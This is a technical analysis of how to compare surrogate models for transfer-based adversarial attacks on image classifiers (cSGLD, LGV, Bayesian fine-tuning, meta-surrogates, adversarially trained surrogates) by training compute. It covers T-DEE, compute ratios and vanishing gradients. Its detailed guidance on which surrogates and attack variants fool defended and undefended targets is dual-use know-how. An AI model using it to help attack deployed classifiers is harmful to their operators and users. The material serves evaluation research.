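Gubri and colleagues report a T-DEE of 4.34. They measured every ensemble size from 1 to 15, but their detailed results list only 1, 2, 5 and 15.

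The difference comes mainly from the curve's concave shape. The second network adds 16.5 points, but the next three add only 6.2 points each on average. A concave curve lies above the straight line between any two of its points, so it reaches 90.77% with fewer networks than the line does.

The published T-DEE of 4.34 also shows roughly how far the curve bends. It requires four networks to have a success rate of about 89.7%, while the straight line gives 86.6%.

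The compute ratio follows directly. Each reference network takes 130 epochs and the cSGLD run takes 225, so

$$R = \frac{4.34 \times 130}{225} = 2.51$$

A Deep Ensemble would need about 564 epochs to match what cSGLD achieves with 225, or about 2.51 times as many. Using 4.67 as the equivalent number of models instead would raise this ratio to 2.70 and overstate how much less training cSGLD needs.

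Readers who have only a few ensemble sizes can do better by interpolating the failure rate on a logarithmic scale. Let $f$ be the share of images that the attack fails to turn into errors, so $f = 1 - s$. If each extra network removes a constant share of these failures, then

$$\text{T-DEE} \approx n_a + (n_b - n_a)\,\frac{\ln(f_a / f_m)}{\ln(f_a / f_b)}$$

In the example, the failure rates are 25.75%, 9.23% and 7.19%, and the formula gives 4.41. The table below compares both shortcuts with the published values for every ImageNet attack.

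| Attack and norm | cSGLD success | Straight line | Logarithm of failures | Published T-DEE | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, L2 | 94.41% | 4.97 | 4.95 | 4.91 | 2.84 |
| I-FGSM, L-infinity | 90.77% | 4.67 | 4.41 | 4.34 | 2.51 |
| MI-FGSM, L2 | 93.42% | 4.82 | 4.64 | 4.69 | 2.71 |
| MI-FGSM, L-infinity | 93.61% | 4.68 | 4.37 | 4.38 | 2.53 |
| PGD, L2 | 91.81% | 4.97 | 4.94 | 5.00 | 2.89 |
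| PGD, L-infinity | 88.76% | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 2.56 |
| FGSM, L2 | 58.91% | 5.72 | 5.63 | 5.81 | 3.35 |
| FGSM, L-infinity | 67.17% | 6.49 | 6.26 | 5.98 | 3.46 |

For the six iterative attacks, the logarithmic formula is within 0.07 networks of the published value, while the straight line is off by as much as 0.33. The formula is less accurate on CIFAR-10, removing only about half of the straight line's error for iterative L-infinity attacks. The formula is a stopgap for incomplete results, and measuring the missing ensemble sizes is better.

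Concavity can't explain why the straight line is slightly too low for PGD and FGSM under L2, but noise probably can. The published values are averages over three attack runs. Because the curve flattens, a run with an unusually high success rate raises T-DEE more than a run that is low by the same amount lowers it. Averaging T-DEE over runs therefore gives a somewhat higher figure than calculating it from the average success rates.

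### What the ImageNet results show

T-DEE on ImageNet ranges from 4.34 to 5.98, and the compute ratio from 2.51 to 3.46. (Gubri and colleagues give the lower end of the T-DEE range as 4.38 in their text, but their detailed results list 4.34.)

The top of both ranges comes from FGSM, where cSGLD also had more backward passes, so the ratio of 3.46 partly reflects the extra attack compute. With the iterative attacks, attack compute is equal and the ratio is between 2.51 and 2.89. This range is the better estimate of how much training compute cSGLD saves.

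T-DEE also measures the redundancy discussed in the previous section. Under I-FGSM with the L-infinity norm, the 15 cSGLD models on ImageNet were equivalent to 4.34 independent networks, or 0.29 each. On CIFAR-10, 30 models were equivalent to 3.76, or about 0.13 each. But the CIFAR-10 surrogate was more efficient. Its 30 models took 300 epochs to train, the same as one reference network, so its compute ratio was also 3.76.

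A high T-DEE doesn't imply a high success rate. With MI-FGSM on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, cSGLD fooled the target on 94.20% of images but had a T-DEE of only 2.88. With FGSM on ImageNet, its T-DEE was twice as high, but its success rate was 67.17%. An evaluator needs the success rate to know how vulnerable a target is.

### Precision falls as the curve flattens

Like the matching compute on a compute curve, T-DEE is less certain where the reference curve is flat:

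$$\text{error in T-DEE} \approx \frac{\text{error in success rate}}{\text{points gained per extra network}}$$

In the I-FGSM example, success rises by an average of 6.2 points per added network between two and five networks, so one point corresponds to 0.16 networks, or 21 epochs. Between five and fifteen networks, the average gain is only 0.55 points per network, so one point corresponds to 1.8 networks, or about 240 epochs, which is more than the whole cSGLD run. A one-point error in success therefore changes the compute ratio by 0.09 in the first range and by more than 1 in the second.

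These are averages over each stretch. If four networks reach about 89.7%, as the published T-DEE implies, the fifth adds only 3.1 points. A one-point error near the cSGLD result would then shift the equivalent number by about 0.32 networks, twice the average for that stretch.

Near a bend in the curve, an error in the success rate also changes T-DEE more in one direction than in the other. Under the L2 norm, cSGLD reached 94.41% with I-FGSM and five networks reached 94.53%. With only the four listed ensemble sizes, T-DEE is 4.97. A success rate half a percentage point lower would reduce it by 0.1, while one half a point higher would raise it by almost 1, to 5.95. Measuring every ensemble size would make the jump smaller but would not remove the asymmetry, because the curve is flatter above five networks.

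The problem is worst for MI-FGSM on CIFAR-10 under L2, where going from five networks to fifteen raises success by only 2.2 points, so one point corresponds to about 4.5 networks. Gubri and colleagues report a T-DEE of 5.56 with a standard deviation of 0.80, by far the largest spread among their results. Linear interpolation between the listed sizes gives 7.85. The difference of 2.3 networks equals almost 700 epochs of training and comes entirely from how one interpolates between two points.

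A symmetric error bar is misleading in such cases. Researchers can instead recalculate T-DEE each time they resample the test images, using the method described for compute curves, and report the middle 95% of the results. The reference curve would also change with a different choice of networks. The original DEE includes bounds that account for this, and researchers could calculate similar bounds for T-DEE using success rates from several groups of networks.

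Researchers can also avoid the flat part of the curve by choosing a harder test. Success with FGSM on ImageNet under L-infinity still rises by 1.1 points per network between five and fifteen networks. One point therefore corresponds to 0.9 networks, half as many as with I-FGSM over the same range.

### Values outside the measured range

Interpolation works only if the method's success rate falls within the range of the reference curve. Gubri and colleagues report ">15" for 8 of the 24 combinations of dataset, attack and norm they tested, because fifteen networks did worse than cSGLD. Statisticians call such values censored because only a limit is known.

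All eight censored values come from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and seven involve the L2 norm. They cover very different results. With FGSM on MNIST under L-infinity, cSGLD's success rate is 3.8 points higher than that of fifteen networks (34.90% against 31.08%). With I-FGSM on MNIST under L2, it is 71 points higher (97.65% against 26.46%). Reporting the gap in success rate next to the censored value would let readers tell these cases apart.

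In the first case a somewhat larger ensemble might catch up, but in the second probably no number of networks would. For I-FGSM on CIFAR-10 under L2, if each doubling of the ensemble kept adding 2.1 points, as the most recent one did, a match would take more than 300,000 networks. An estimate that large is mainly a sign that the reference has failed, here because most of its gradients vanish.

Three of the eight L-infinity and L2 values on CIFAR-10 are censored, meaning they are known only to be above 15. The other five average 4.9, but that average leaves out cSGLD's best results. Counting each censored value as 15 gives an average of 8.7, which is only a lower limit. The median is safer because it doesn't depend on how far above 15 the censored values are, as long as they make up fewer than half of the total. On CIFAR-10 it is 7.1, halfway between 5.56 and 8.72.

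A lower bound on T-DEE has to be converted to a compute ratio, just as an exact value does. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a reference network and a cSGLD run take the same number of epochs, so a T-DEE above 15 means a compute ratio above 15. On ImageNet, the same bound would mean a ratio above 8.7.

The lower end has a similar problem. Because the formula starts at one network, any method that transfers worse than a single network gets a T-DEE of exactly 1, the same as a method that only just matches it. Reporting the weaker method's score as "below 1" would be more informative.

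This happens in the CIFAR-10 version of the I-FGSM test with a held-out architecture. Gubri and colleagues trained either one cSGLD surrogate, one ordinary network or four ordinary networks for each of the other four architectures. Applying the T-DEE formula to their L-infinity results gives these equivalents, in ordinary networks per architecture:

| Held-out target | One network each | Four networks each | cSGLD | Equivalent |
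|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet-110 | 87.02% | 96.50% | 96.38% | 3.96 |
| PreResNet-164 | 88.86% | 97.01% | 96.51% | 3.82 |
| WideResNet | 74.84% | 89.23% | 84.75% | 3.07 |
| VGG-16 | 44.99% | 59.80% | 49.19% | 1.85 |
| VGG-19 | 45.55% | 59.08% | 45.17% | below 1 |

These values are probably somewhat too high because they come from only two reference points. They are also compute ratios, since cSGLD and one ordinary network each took 300 epochs per architecture. cSGLD did nearly as well against the two PreResNets as ordinary training with four times the compute, but it gave no advantage against VGG-19. Under L2, cSGLD beat four networks per architecture on all five targets, so every equivalent number of networks is above 4.

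### When the reference curve does not rise

T-DEE relies on the assumption that attacks transfer better as the number of independent networks grows. This did not hold for FGSM on MNIST under L2, where the success rate was 8.62% with one network, 7.42% with two, 7.95% with five and 7.52% with fifteen. The test used almost 10,000 images, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 1.1-point drop from one network to fifteen.

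A curve like this can match one success rate to several ensemble sizes. Suppose a method succeeded on 7.8% of images. Interpolation would give equivalents of 1.7, 4.2 and 8.5 networks, because the curve crosses that level three times. Under the formal definition, the equivalent would be 1, since a single network already exceeds 7.8%, even though the method also beats an ensemble of fifteen.

The cSGLD surrogate reached 75.09% in this test, far above anything on the curve, and its T-DEE is again given as ">15". That is misleading because it suggests that a large enough ensemble would catch up, whereas larger ensembles came no closer in the measurements.

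Gubri and colleagues warn that T-DEE may be unreliable when the curve doesn't rise, and they say this test is the only such case in their experiments. Their MNIST results for convolutional networks, for which they didn't calculate T-DEE, contain another. With I-FGSM under L2 against a target of the same architecture, success rose from 14.80% with one network to 28.69% with five. It then fell to 23.84% with ten and was 24.33% with fifteen, a decline that measuring only one and five networks would have missed.

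Researchers should therefore plot the reference curve before calculating an equivalent from it. If the curve dips by no more than the noise, repeating the attack or testing more images may restore a steady rise. If it clearly falls, it is sensible to report success rates without T-DEE.

### The exaflop figures

Confusing T-DEE with the compute ratio can produce a large error, and is probably the source of the 11.6 exaflops discussed in the section on counting compute. Multiplying cSGLD's 2.36 exaflops by the T-DEE of 4.91 gives 11.6, while multiplying by the compute ratio of 2.84 gives 6.7. The abstract of the 2022 published version by Gubri and colleagues still has the 11.6 figure.

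The introduction to the same work gives a different comparison, 2.36 exaflops against 5.92 exaflops. This comparison uses the compute ratio correctly, since $2.36 \times 2.51 = 5.92$ for I-FGSM under L-infinity. Gubri repeats both comparisons in his dissertation without reconciling them.

No other test explains the 11.6 as well. The only other ImageNet test in which cSGLD's success rounds to 94% is MI-FGSM under L-infinity, and multiplying its T-DEE by 2.36 gives 10.3. This explanation is inferred from arithmetic, and the code behind the figure could show that the 11.6 came from somewhere else.

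The mistake would have gone unnoticed on CIFAR-10 or MNIST. On those datasets, one reference network trains for as many epochs as the cSGLD run, so multiplying by T-DEE gives the correct total.

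## Pretrained, fine-tuned and adversarially trained surrogates

The compute totals so far include all of a surrogate's training, no matter who did it. But many attackers download a trained network and either attack it directly or train it a little further. Leaving out the compute used to train the downloaded network can reduce a surrogate's total by a factor of ten or more.

### Full cost and added cost

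Full compute is all the compute that went into the surrogate's weights, including training by other people. Added compute is only what the attacker uses after downloading whatever is available. A ResNet-50 that someone else trained for 130 epochs has a full compute of 130 epochs and an added compute of zero.

Researchers who want to know how efficiently a training method uses compute to improve transfer should count all the compute used to train the surrogate, including pretraining. This total also applies to an attacker whose task is so unusual that nobody has published a network for it. To judge who could carry out an attack today, it is better to count only the compute used beyond training the published network.

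The weakness of added compute as a measure is that it depends on what other people have published. The table below applies both measures to ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNet, using the schedules from earlier sections and the LGV schedule, which the next part describes.

| Surrogate | Full cost (epochs) | Added cost if one network is online | Added cost if fifteen are online |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 130 | 0 | 0 |
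| LGV, 40 models | 140 | 10 | 10 |
| SWAG, 15 models | 140.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| FGE, 15 models | 160 | 30 | 30 |
| cSGLD, 15 models | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| Five independent networks | 650 | 520 | 0 |

When all training is counted, cSGLD needs about a third as much as five independent networks. If those five networks can be downloaded, the attacker doesn't have to train them, while cSGLD still needs 225 epochs because it trains from scratch. Such downloads are plausible, since the cSGLD study took its fifteen networks from earlier work. The attacker's additional training should therefore be reported with a list of the networks assumed to be downloaded.

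As with tuning, the same rule for counting training compute must apply to the baseline and the method under test. Counting 10 epochs for a fine-tuned surrogate but 260 for a pair of ordinary networks would be unfair, because the attacker could also download at least one of the pair.

### LGV: ten more epochs at a high learning rate

In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) build a surrogate from the "large geometric vicinity" of a trained network. They start from a ResNet-50 trained for 130 epochs and resume training at a constant learning rate of 0.05, half the initial rate of ordinary training. They save the weights four times per epoch for ten epochs, which gives 40 models. The attack uses one model per step, so a 50-step attack uses ten of them twice.

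The high learning rate pushes the network out of its low-loss region, raising the training loss from 0.95 to 3.1. The 40 models together classify 70.83% of test images correctly, compared with 76.14% for the starting network. As a group they are much better surrogates than the starting network, but attacks made on most of the individual models transfer less well than attacks made on that network.

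The success rates below are for an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and 50 backward passes per image.

| Surrogate and attack | Full cost | Added cost | ResNet-50 target | VGG-19 target | Inception-v3 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, I-FGSM | 130 | 0 | 45.3% | 16.6% | 5.3% |
| One network, with momentum and Input Diversity | 130 | 0 | 81.2% | 46.7% | 19.4% |
| 50 noisy copies of one network, I-FGSM | 131.7 | 1.7 | 60.6% | 22.7% | 6.6% |
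| LGV, I-FGSM | 140 | 10 | 95.4% | 67.8% | 25.3% |
| LGV, with momentum and Input Diversity | 140 | 10 | 96.9% | 82.2% | 45.4% |

The noisy copies come from adding random numbers to the starting weights. Making them requires no gradients, only the batch-normalisation passes that SWAG also needs. For fifty copies, those passes take about as much compute as 1.7 training epochs.

Gubri and colleagues' comparison of LGV with a single network is close to an equal-compute test when all training is counted, although they don't present it as one. LGV uses 7.7% more training and more than doubles the success rate against ResNet-50. The extra epochs alone don't explain this, because the benefit shrank quickly at learning rates below 0.005 even with the same amount of training. They suggest that models trained at low rates stay too close to the starting network. Very high rates also fail, with success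 falling from 95% to 9% when the rate was raised from 0.1 to 1.

This may also explain part of SWAG's performance in the cSGLD study, where SWAG used a constant learning rate one-fiftieth of LGV's. Neither study compares the two methods directly.

An attacker with no training budget can get much of LGV's benefit by improving the attack. Momentum and Input Diversity give the single network 36 of the 50 points that LGV gains against ResNet-50. Adding the Skip Gradient Method raises its success rate against Inception-v3 to 23.6%, less than two points behind plain LGV. But momentum and Input Diversity also raise LGV's success rate against Inception-v3 to 45.4%. A comparison that uses these techniques with only one of the surrogates would therefore be misleading, whichever one it is.

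Gubri and colleagues found that five epochs of LGV gave similar results to the full schedule on most targets. Using five epochs halves the added training compute but lowers the total by less than 4%. Saving two models per epoch instead of four also worsened results only slightly.

Tuning the learning rate matters far more when counting only the compute added after the starting network was trained. Testing thirteen learning rates for ten epochs each takes 130 epochs, as many as training the starting network. This roughly doubles the total compute but multiplies the added compute by thirteen. LGV works at learning rates from 0.01 to 0.1, so an attacker probably wouldn't need a fine search.

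### Why nearby weights help

Gubri and colleagues attribute LGV's success partly to flatness, meaning that small changes to the weights barely change the loss. They measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which was 558 for the starting network, 168 on average for individual LGV models and 30 for a network formed by averaging the weights of those models. They conjecture that the target's loss surface resembles the surrogate's but is slightly shifted, so an adversarial example on a broad peak is more likely to still work on the target.

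Flatness alone can't explain transferability, because the individual LGV models are flatter than the starting network but transfer worse. The directions in which the LGV models differ also matter. Adding random noise to the averaged network improved transfer by 6.9 points on average across targets and norms, but the LGV models themselves did another 16.1 points better.

These directions help even in another network. The researchers took the differences among LGV models from one run, halved them and added them to an independently trained ResNet-50. Success against a ResNet-50 target reached 73.3%, compared with 60.8% for random noise of a suitable size. An attacker who downloaded both the network and the differences would need no further training to build this surrogate, except the batch-normalisation passes. Training everything from scratch would take 270 epochs, with 130 for the new network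 and 140 for the LGV run that supplied the differences.

### What the LGV results can't be compared with

LGV's 95.4% is hard to compare directly with the 90.77% that cSGLD reached with 225 epochs, because the two studies' single-network baselines differ. Both studies used ResNet-50 surrogates and targets, the same perturbation budget and 50 steps of I-FGSM. Yet the baseline was 45.3% in the LGV study and 57.79% in the cSGLD study, although both used networks trained for 130 epochs.

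The images are a likely cause. Gubri and colleagues tested LGV on 2,000 images that all eight of their targets classify correctly, and such images are probably harder to attack. LGV started from a lower baseline and finished higher, which suggests that it's the stronger surrogate despite using less total compute. Measuring the difference would require testing the surrogates on the same images and targets.

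There is also no comparison with a Deep Ensemble. At a full cost of 140 epochs an ensemble has room for only one network, so LGV clearly wins at that budget. How many independent networks would match it is unknown. Finding out would take little compute because the networks already exist. Attacking 2,000 images with ensembles of every size from 1 to 15 takes

$$2{,}000 \times 50 \times 15 = 1.5 \text{ million}$$

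backward passes, less than 1% of the number needed to train one network.

Even with that answer, the compute ratio would depend heavily on whether we count total compute or only added compute. If LGV matched four networks, the ratio of total compute would be $4 \times 130 / 140$, or 3.7. If the attacker could download one network and had to train the other three, the ratio of added compute would be $3 \times 130 / 10$, or 39. If all four were available online, the ratio of added compute would be zero.

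### Bayesian fine-tuning

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, also begin with a finished network and train it for ten more epochs. They treat the surrogate as a Gaussian distribution of weights around a central set $w$, from which the attack can draw new models at every step. Fine-tuning lowers the loss at the worst weights near $w$ as well as at $w$ itself, so that models drawn from the distribution work well. Each update uses the gradient

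$$g = \nabla L(w) + \frac{1}{\gamma}\left[\nabla L(w + \gamma \Delta w^*) - \nabla L(w)\right]$$

where $\Delta w^*$ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest and $\gamma$ is a small constant.

This formula uses two gradients, one at $w$ and one at the shifted weights. Ten epochs of this training should therefore take about as much compute as twenty ordinary epochs, although Li and colleagues describe the time complexity as "just as normal". If the starting network was trained for 130 epochs, the total compute is equivalent to about 150 ordinary epochs, including about 20 for this additional training.

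The main ImageNet test of Bayesian fine-tuning used a ResNet-50 surrogate, ten target models with other architectures and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Average attack success rates were 27.69% for plain I-FGSM, 72.28% for LGV and 91.33% for Bayesian fine-tuning. Apart from LGV, the competing methods change only the attack, so their surrogates got no extra training.

If LGV followed its published schedule, it trained for ten extra epochs, which is about half the compute that Bayesian fine-tuning added. Doubling LGV's training would probably not close the 19-point gap, because Gubri and colleagues found that LGV had levelled off by ten epochs. On CIFAR-10 the gap was 4.2 points (83.38% against 79.17%), so a longer LGV run is a more important control there.

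Results from the same CIFAR-10 test show how much of the improvement needs training at all:

| Surrogate | Extra training | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| One network | None | 43.06% |
| Random noise around the network's weights | None | 57.36% |
| Random noise after Bayesian fine-tuning | 10 epochs, two gradients per step | 78.98% |
| The same, with SWAG's estimate of the spread | 10 epochs, two gradients per step | 83.38% |

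Noise alone gives 14 of the 40 points, and fine-tuning gives another 22. The table doesn't isolate the value of the Bayesian objective, because it has no row for ten epochs of simpler training. LGV is the closest comparison, and its 79.17% is almost the same as the result for fine-tuning without SWAG.

In another test, which side used more compute depends on whether the networks' original training is counted. Li and colleagues compared attacks using their Bayesian fine-tuned ResNet-50 with attacks using an ensemble of ResNet-50, Inception-v3, MobileNet and MNASNet. The better of two ensemble attacks averaged 57.52% on seven targets, against 92.21% for the fine-tuned surrogate. If all four networks were downloaded and only additional compute is counted, the ensemble used none and the fine-tuned surrogate used about 20 epochs' worth. If the original training is counted too, the ensemble almost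 certainly used more, because it contains the same ResNet-50 design plus three other trained networks. Fine-tuning still scored about 35 points higher, so ordinary training of those extra networks was a poor use of compute.

The comparison with cSGLD is closer to equal in training compute. Li and colleagues report 97.14% against a ResNet-50 target and compare it with 78.71% from the cSGLD study, where the surrogate was trained for 135 epochs. A 225-epoch cSGLD surrogate reached 90.77%, but the 135-epoch run is the right comparison when all training compute is counted, because 150 epochs would allow only three complete cSGLD cycles. However, the 97.14% and 78.71% figures come from separate experiments, and the LGV baseline shows how much such experiments can differ.

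Attack compute also makes the comparison uncertain. Li and colleagues match the number of attack steps, but each step of their method takes one backward pass for every model it samples.

### Meta-surrogates

Most surrogates are trained only to classify images. In *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021) instead train a network, which they call a meta-surrogate, specifically so that adversarial examples crafted on it fool other models. At each training step, they attack the meta-surrogate, feed the resulting examples to a set of ordinary source models and measure how badly those models perform. They then adjust the meta-surrogate's weights to make the examples more damaging, which requires computing gradients through the attack.

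On CIFAR-10, each training iteration includes seven attack steps and eight source models. Qin and colleagues put its cost at about 2.5 trillion flops. With 50,000 images, a batch size of 64 and 60 epochs, the total is

$$\frac{50{,}000}{64} \times 60 \times 2.5 \times 10^{12} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{17}$$

or 0.12 exaflops. That is about 39 billion flops per image at each iteration, if the reported figure covers the whole batch. An ordinary training step for ResNet-50 takes about 25 billion, on an image with 49 times as many pixels. Sixty epochs of meta-surrogate training are therefore nothing like sixty ordinary epochs.

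The 0.12 exaflops is additional compute and excludes training the source models. Qin and colleagues trained all eight themselves for 200 epochs each, so the full total includes another 1,600 epochs of ordinary training on networks of various sizes.

Most of the baselines attack the same eight source models with no further training. Across eight targets, the meta-surrogate beat PGD with momentum by 5.5 to 21.6 points, but it beat AEG by only 1.0 to 5.9 points. AEG is the one baseline that also received extra training. Qin and colleagues trained its perturbation generator and an accompanying classifier for 500 epochs. Much of the meta-surrogate's apparent advantage therefore disappears against a baseline that was also trained, though without a flop count for AEG it isn't clear which of the two used more compute. A more direct control would use 0.12 exaflops to train additional source models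 and attack the larger ensemble.

The meta-surrogate saves compute during the attack. Ten steps need ten backward passes through one small network, compared with eighty for the ensemble of eight source models. The extra training is therefore more worthwhile for an attacker with many images to alter.

On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues trained in three stages with shrinking batch sizes. Multiplying iterations by batch sizes gives 8 million images, or 6.2 epochs, but each image again requires attack steps and passes through the source models. They also had to train one meta-surrogate twice. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the only source model, the first version fooled Inception-v3 on 44.7% of images, well below a simple baseline at 64.7%. Retraining with an architecture closer to the source model raised the rate to 64.3%, so the compute for that result includes both runs.

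### Why adversarial training makes each epoch more expensive

For each batch of images, adversarial training usually runs $K$ attack steps against the network in its current state, then updates the weights using the altered images. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass, and so does the update. One training step therefore takes about $K + 1$ times as much compute as an ordinary one:

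$$C_{\text{adv}} \approx (K + 1) \times C_{\text{ordinary}}$$

With ten attack steps, 130 epochs of adversarial training take as much compute as 1,430 ordinary epochs. Comparing this network with an ordinary one after 130 epochs each would therefore ignore an elevenfold difference in training compute.

The true multiple can be lower because an attack step needs no gradient for the weights. Efficient software can therefore skip about a third of the work in an ordinary training step, which makes the multiple $1 + 2K/3$, or 7.7 for ten attack steps.

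The label "adversarially trained" doesn't determine how much compute a model's training took either. Qin and colleagues used a separate ordinary network to craft one adversarial example per training image in advance, then trained their robust targets on the original and altered images together. This roughly doubles the compute per epoch, and the total also includes the compute for the separate network.

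### Robust surrogates against robust targets

An adversarially trained surrogate can be worth the compute needed to train it when the target is also defended. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested nine attacks across 181 models in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They took their defended models from RobustBench, a public collection that includes many adversarially trained networks, and used the weakest, median and strongest as surrogates on each dataset.

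The table gives the targets' average error over all nine attacks. It counts every test image, including those the targets misclassify without an attack.

| Dataset and target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5.98% | 77.41% | 20.70% to 28.21% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.28% | 14.82% | 19.43% to 21.28% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.22% | 57.43% | 29.58% to 32.38% |
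| ImageNet, defended | 28.34% | 30.04% | 31.75% to 32.72% |

Attacks made on defended surrogates transfer better to defended targets but much worse to ordinary ones. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended therefore can't choose the right surrogate by compute alone.

Fenaux and colleagues argue that benchmarks understate the threat when they use only undefended surrogates. They model the attack as a game in which the defender chooses whether to defend the target, and the attacker chooses an attack and a type of surrogate. Allowing the attacker to use defended surrogates raised the target's expected error by 12.58 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 points on ImageNet.

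On CIFAR-10, the best attack with an undefended surrogate produced 16.89% error against defended targets, and the best with the median defended surrogate produced 29.47%. The targets misclassify 12.28% of images without any attack. Subtracting that baseline and dividing by the share they classify correctly gives approximate transfer success rates of 5% and 20%, a gap of about 14 points before rounding. The same conversion gives a gap of about 6 points on ImageNet.

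These comparisons don't include training compute. That is reasonable if we count only the compute an attacker adds, because anyone can download the RobustBench models, and an evaluator who leaves them out will underestimate what an attacker can do without further training. If we count all training compute, however, the comparison may be between one network that took a lot of compute to train and others that took far less.

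Fenaux and colleagues chose ten defended CIFAR-10 models that spanned the range of robustness and found no consistent relation between a model's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transferred to other defended models. A lightly defended surrogate that takes less compute to train might therefore work as well as a strongly defended one, although robustness is only a loose guide to training compute.

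When LGV started from the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, undefended targets had an error of 95.48%, while no other attack using that surrogate exceeded 33%. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that LGV's ordinary training at a high learning rate removes the robustness. If we count all the compute used to train the surrogate, the adversarial training was then wasted, since LGV reached 98.43% from an undefended surrogate.

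### What an equal-budget test would require

To find out whether adversarial training is a good use of compute, researchers would have to give ordinary surrogates the same full budget. If an adversarially trained network has $K$ attack steps and $E_{\text{adv}}$ epochs, and an ordinary one has $E$ epochs, the matching number of ordinary networks of the same design is

$$n = \frac{(K+1)\,E_{\text{adv}}}{E}$$

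With ten attack steps and 130 epochs for each network, one robust ResNet-50 should face eleven ordinary ones. If the software skips the unneeded gradients, the fair number is between seven and eight. These are some ways to spend the larger budget:

| Surrogate | Ordinary epochs of compute |
|---|---|
| One robust network, $K = 10$ | 1,430 |
| Eleven ordinary networks | 1,430 |
| Five robust networks, $K = 1$ | 1,300 |
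| One robust network with $K = 4$ and six ordinary networks | 1,430 |
| Six cSGLD runs | 1,350 |

On ImageNet, 1,430 epochs come to about 45 exaflops. Attack compute must match too. Researchers would need each model's network size and its number of attack steps, epochs and training images before they could apply this test to the RobustBench surrogates.

Existing results don't show which option would work better against defended targets. In tests by Li and colleagues, Bayesian fine-tuning of an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate raised success against an adversarially trained EfficientNet from 9.48% with plain I-FGSM to 67.05%, but against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only from 9.26% to 11.02%. Eleven ordinary networks might likewise match the single robust network on some defended targets and do far worse on others, so the test needs several defended targets. It also needs undefended targets,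 where the single robust network would probably do much worse than the eleven ordinary ones.

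## Whether compute-normalised results measure what they claim

A compute ratio can be trusted only if the attack worked properly on the ordinary networks and those networks trained no longer than they needed to. Even then, the ratio may not hold for other architectures, and training compute may be the wrong quantity to divide by.

### When the attack fails on the reference

Vanished gradients stalled the L2 attack on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but they are much rarer with cSGLD. The table lists the shares of vanished gradients that Gubri and colleagues measured on all three datasets, alongside T-DEE, the equivalent number of independent networks.

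| Dataset | Vanished, ordinary network | Vanished, cSGLD | T-DEE, I-FGSM, L-infinity | T-DEE, I-FGSM, L2 | T-DEE, MI-FGSM, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.11% | 0.06% | 4.34 | 4.91 | 4.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.15% | 3.04% | 3.76 | above 15 | 5.56 |
| MNIST | 90.60% | 11.16% | 3.42 | above 15 | above 15 |

On ImageNet, almost no gradients vanish, and the two norms give similar results. On the other datasets, T-DEE stays below 4 under L-infinity, where the attack needs only the gradient's signs, but exceeds 15 under L2. The values above 15 therefore partly reflect the attack's failure on the baseline, a problem the ImageNet ratios don't have.

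Very confident networks are the likely cause. For the usual classification loss, the derivative with respect to the network's raw score $z_k$ for class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$ and $y$ is the correct label. If the network is almost certain of the right answer, $p_y$ is nearly 1 and the other probabilities are nearly 0, so all these derivatives are close to zero. The gradient for each pixel is a weighted sum of them and shrinks with them.

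cSGLD's L2 advantage is real for an attacker who runs standard I-FGSM on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, because they would meet the same failure, but momentum would also largely prevent it without any extra training or backward passes. Momentum raises the L2 success rate of a single ordinary network from 43.17% to 72.34% and leaves cSGLD at about 92%. One likely reason is that MI-FGSM rescales each gradient before accumulating it and again before taking the step, which could correct gradients that one rescaling leaves too small. If each surrogate used the 50-pass attack that suited it best, cSGLD would be worth about six ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, and a value above 15 applies only to an attacker who doesn't notice that the attack has stalled.

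On MNIST, momentum narrows cSGLD's lead over fifteen ordinary networks from 71 points to 5.5. The remaining lead could be a real advantage or a lingering effect of the same failure.

Rerunning the L2 attacks with the margin loss, $\max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y$, would show whether vanished gradients explain the excess. This loss subtracts the correct class's raw score from the highest raw score among the wrong classes. Its derivatives with respect to those two scores are always −1 and 1, respectively, however confident the network is. If the CIFAR-10 equivalent fell to around 4 or 5, as under L-infinity, vanished gradients would explain the whole excess. If it stayed above 15, cSGLD would have some other advantage under L2. The rerun needs no new training. Attacking the roughly 9,300 correctly classified test images with every ensemble size from 1 to 15 takes about 7 million backward passes,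 less than half the number needed to train one reference network.

The rerun could also change how other methods rank. Variational inference beat the Deep Ensemble on CIFAR-10 under L2 but lost to it under L-infinity. Only 2.79% of variational inference's gradients vanish, so its L2 win may have the same cause as cSGLD's.

One of Gubri and colleagues' own results casts doubt on their explanation for cSGLD's success, which is that it samples weights from roughly the right distribution. If that is right, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which they describe as a gold standard for such sampling, should make an excellent surrogate. In their test with a small MNIST network, its attacks fooled a target of the same design on 2.66% of images under L2 and 1.24% under L-infinity, while attacks from one ordinary network fooled it on 44.19% and 58.77%. Vanished gradients are common in both surrogates (86% and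 78%), so they don't obviously account for the difference. The test used one small network with settings copied from another study. It makes the Bayesian explanation for the measured ratios less secure, but doesn't change the ratios themselves.

### How long the reference networks need to train

Each reference network trained for 130 epochs on ImageNet and 300 on CIFAR-10. If a shorter run gives an equally good surrogate, the extra epochs inflate the compute ratio.

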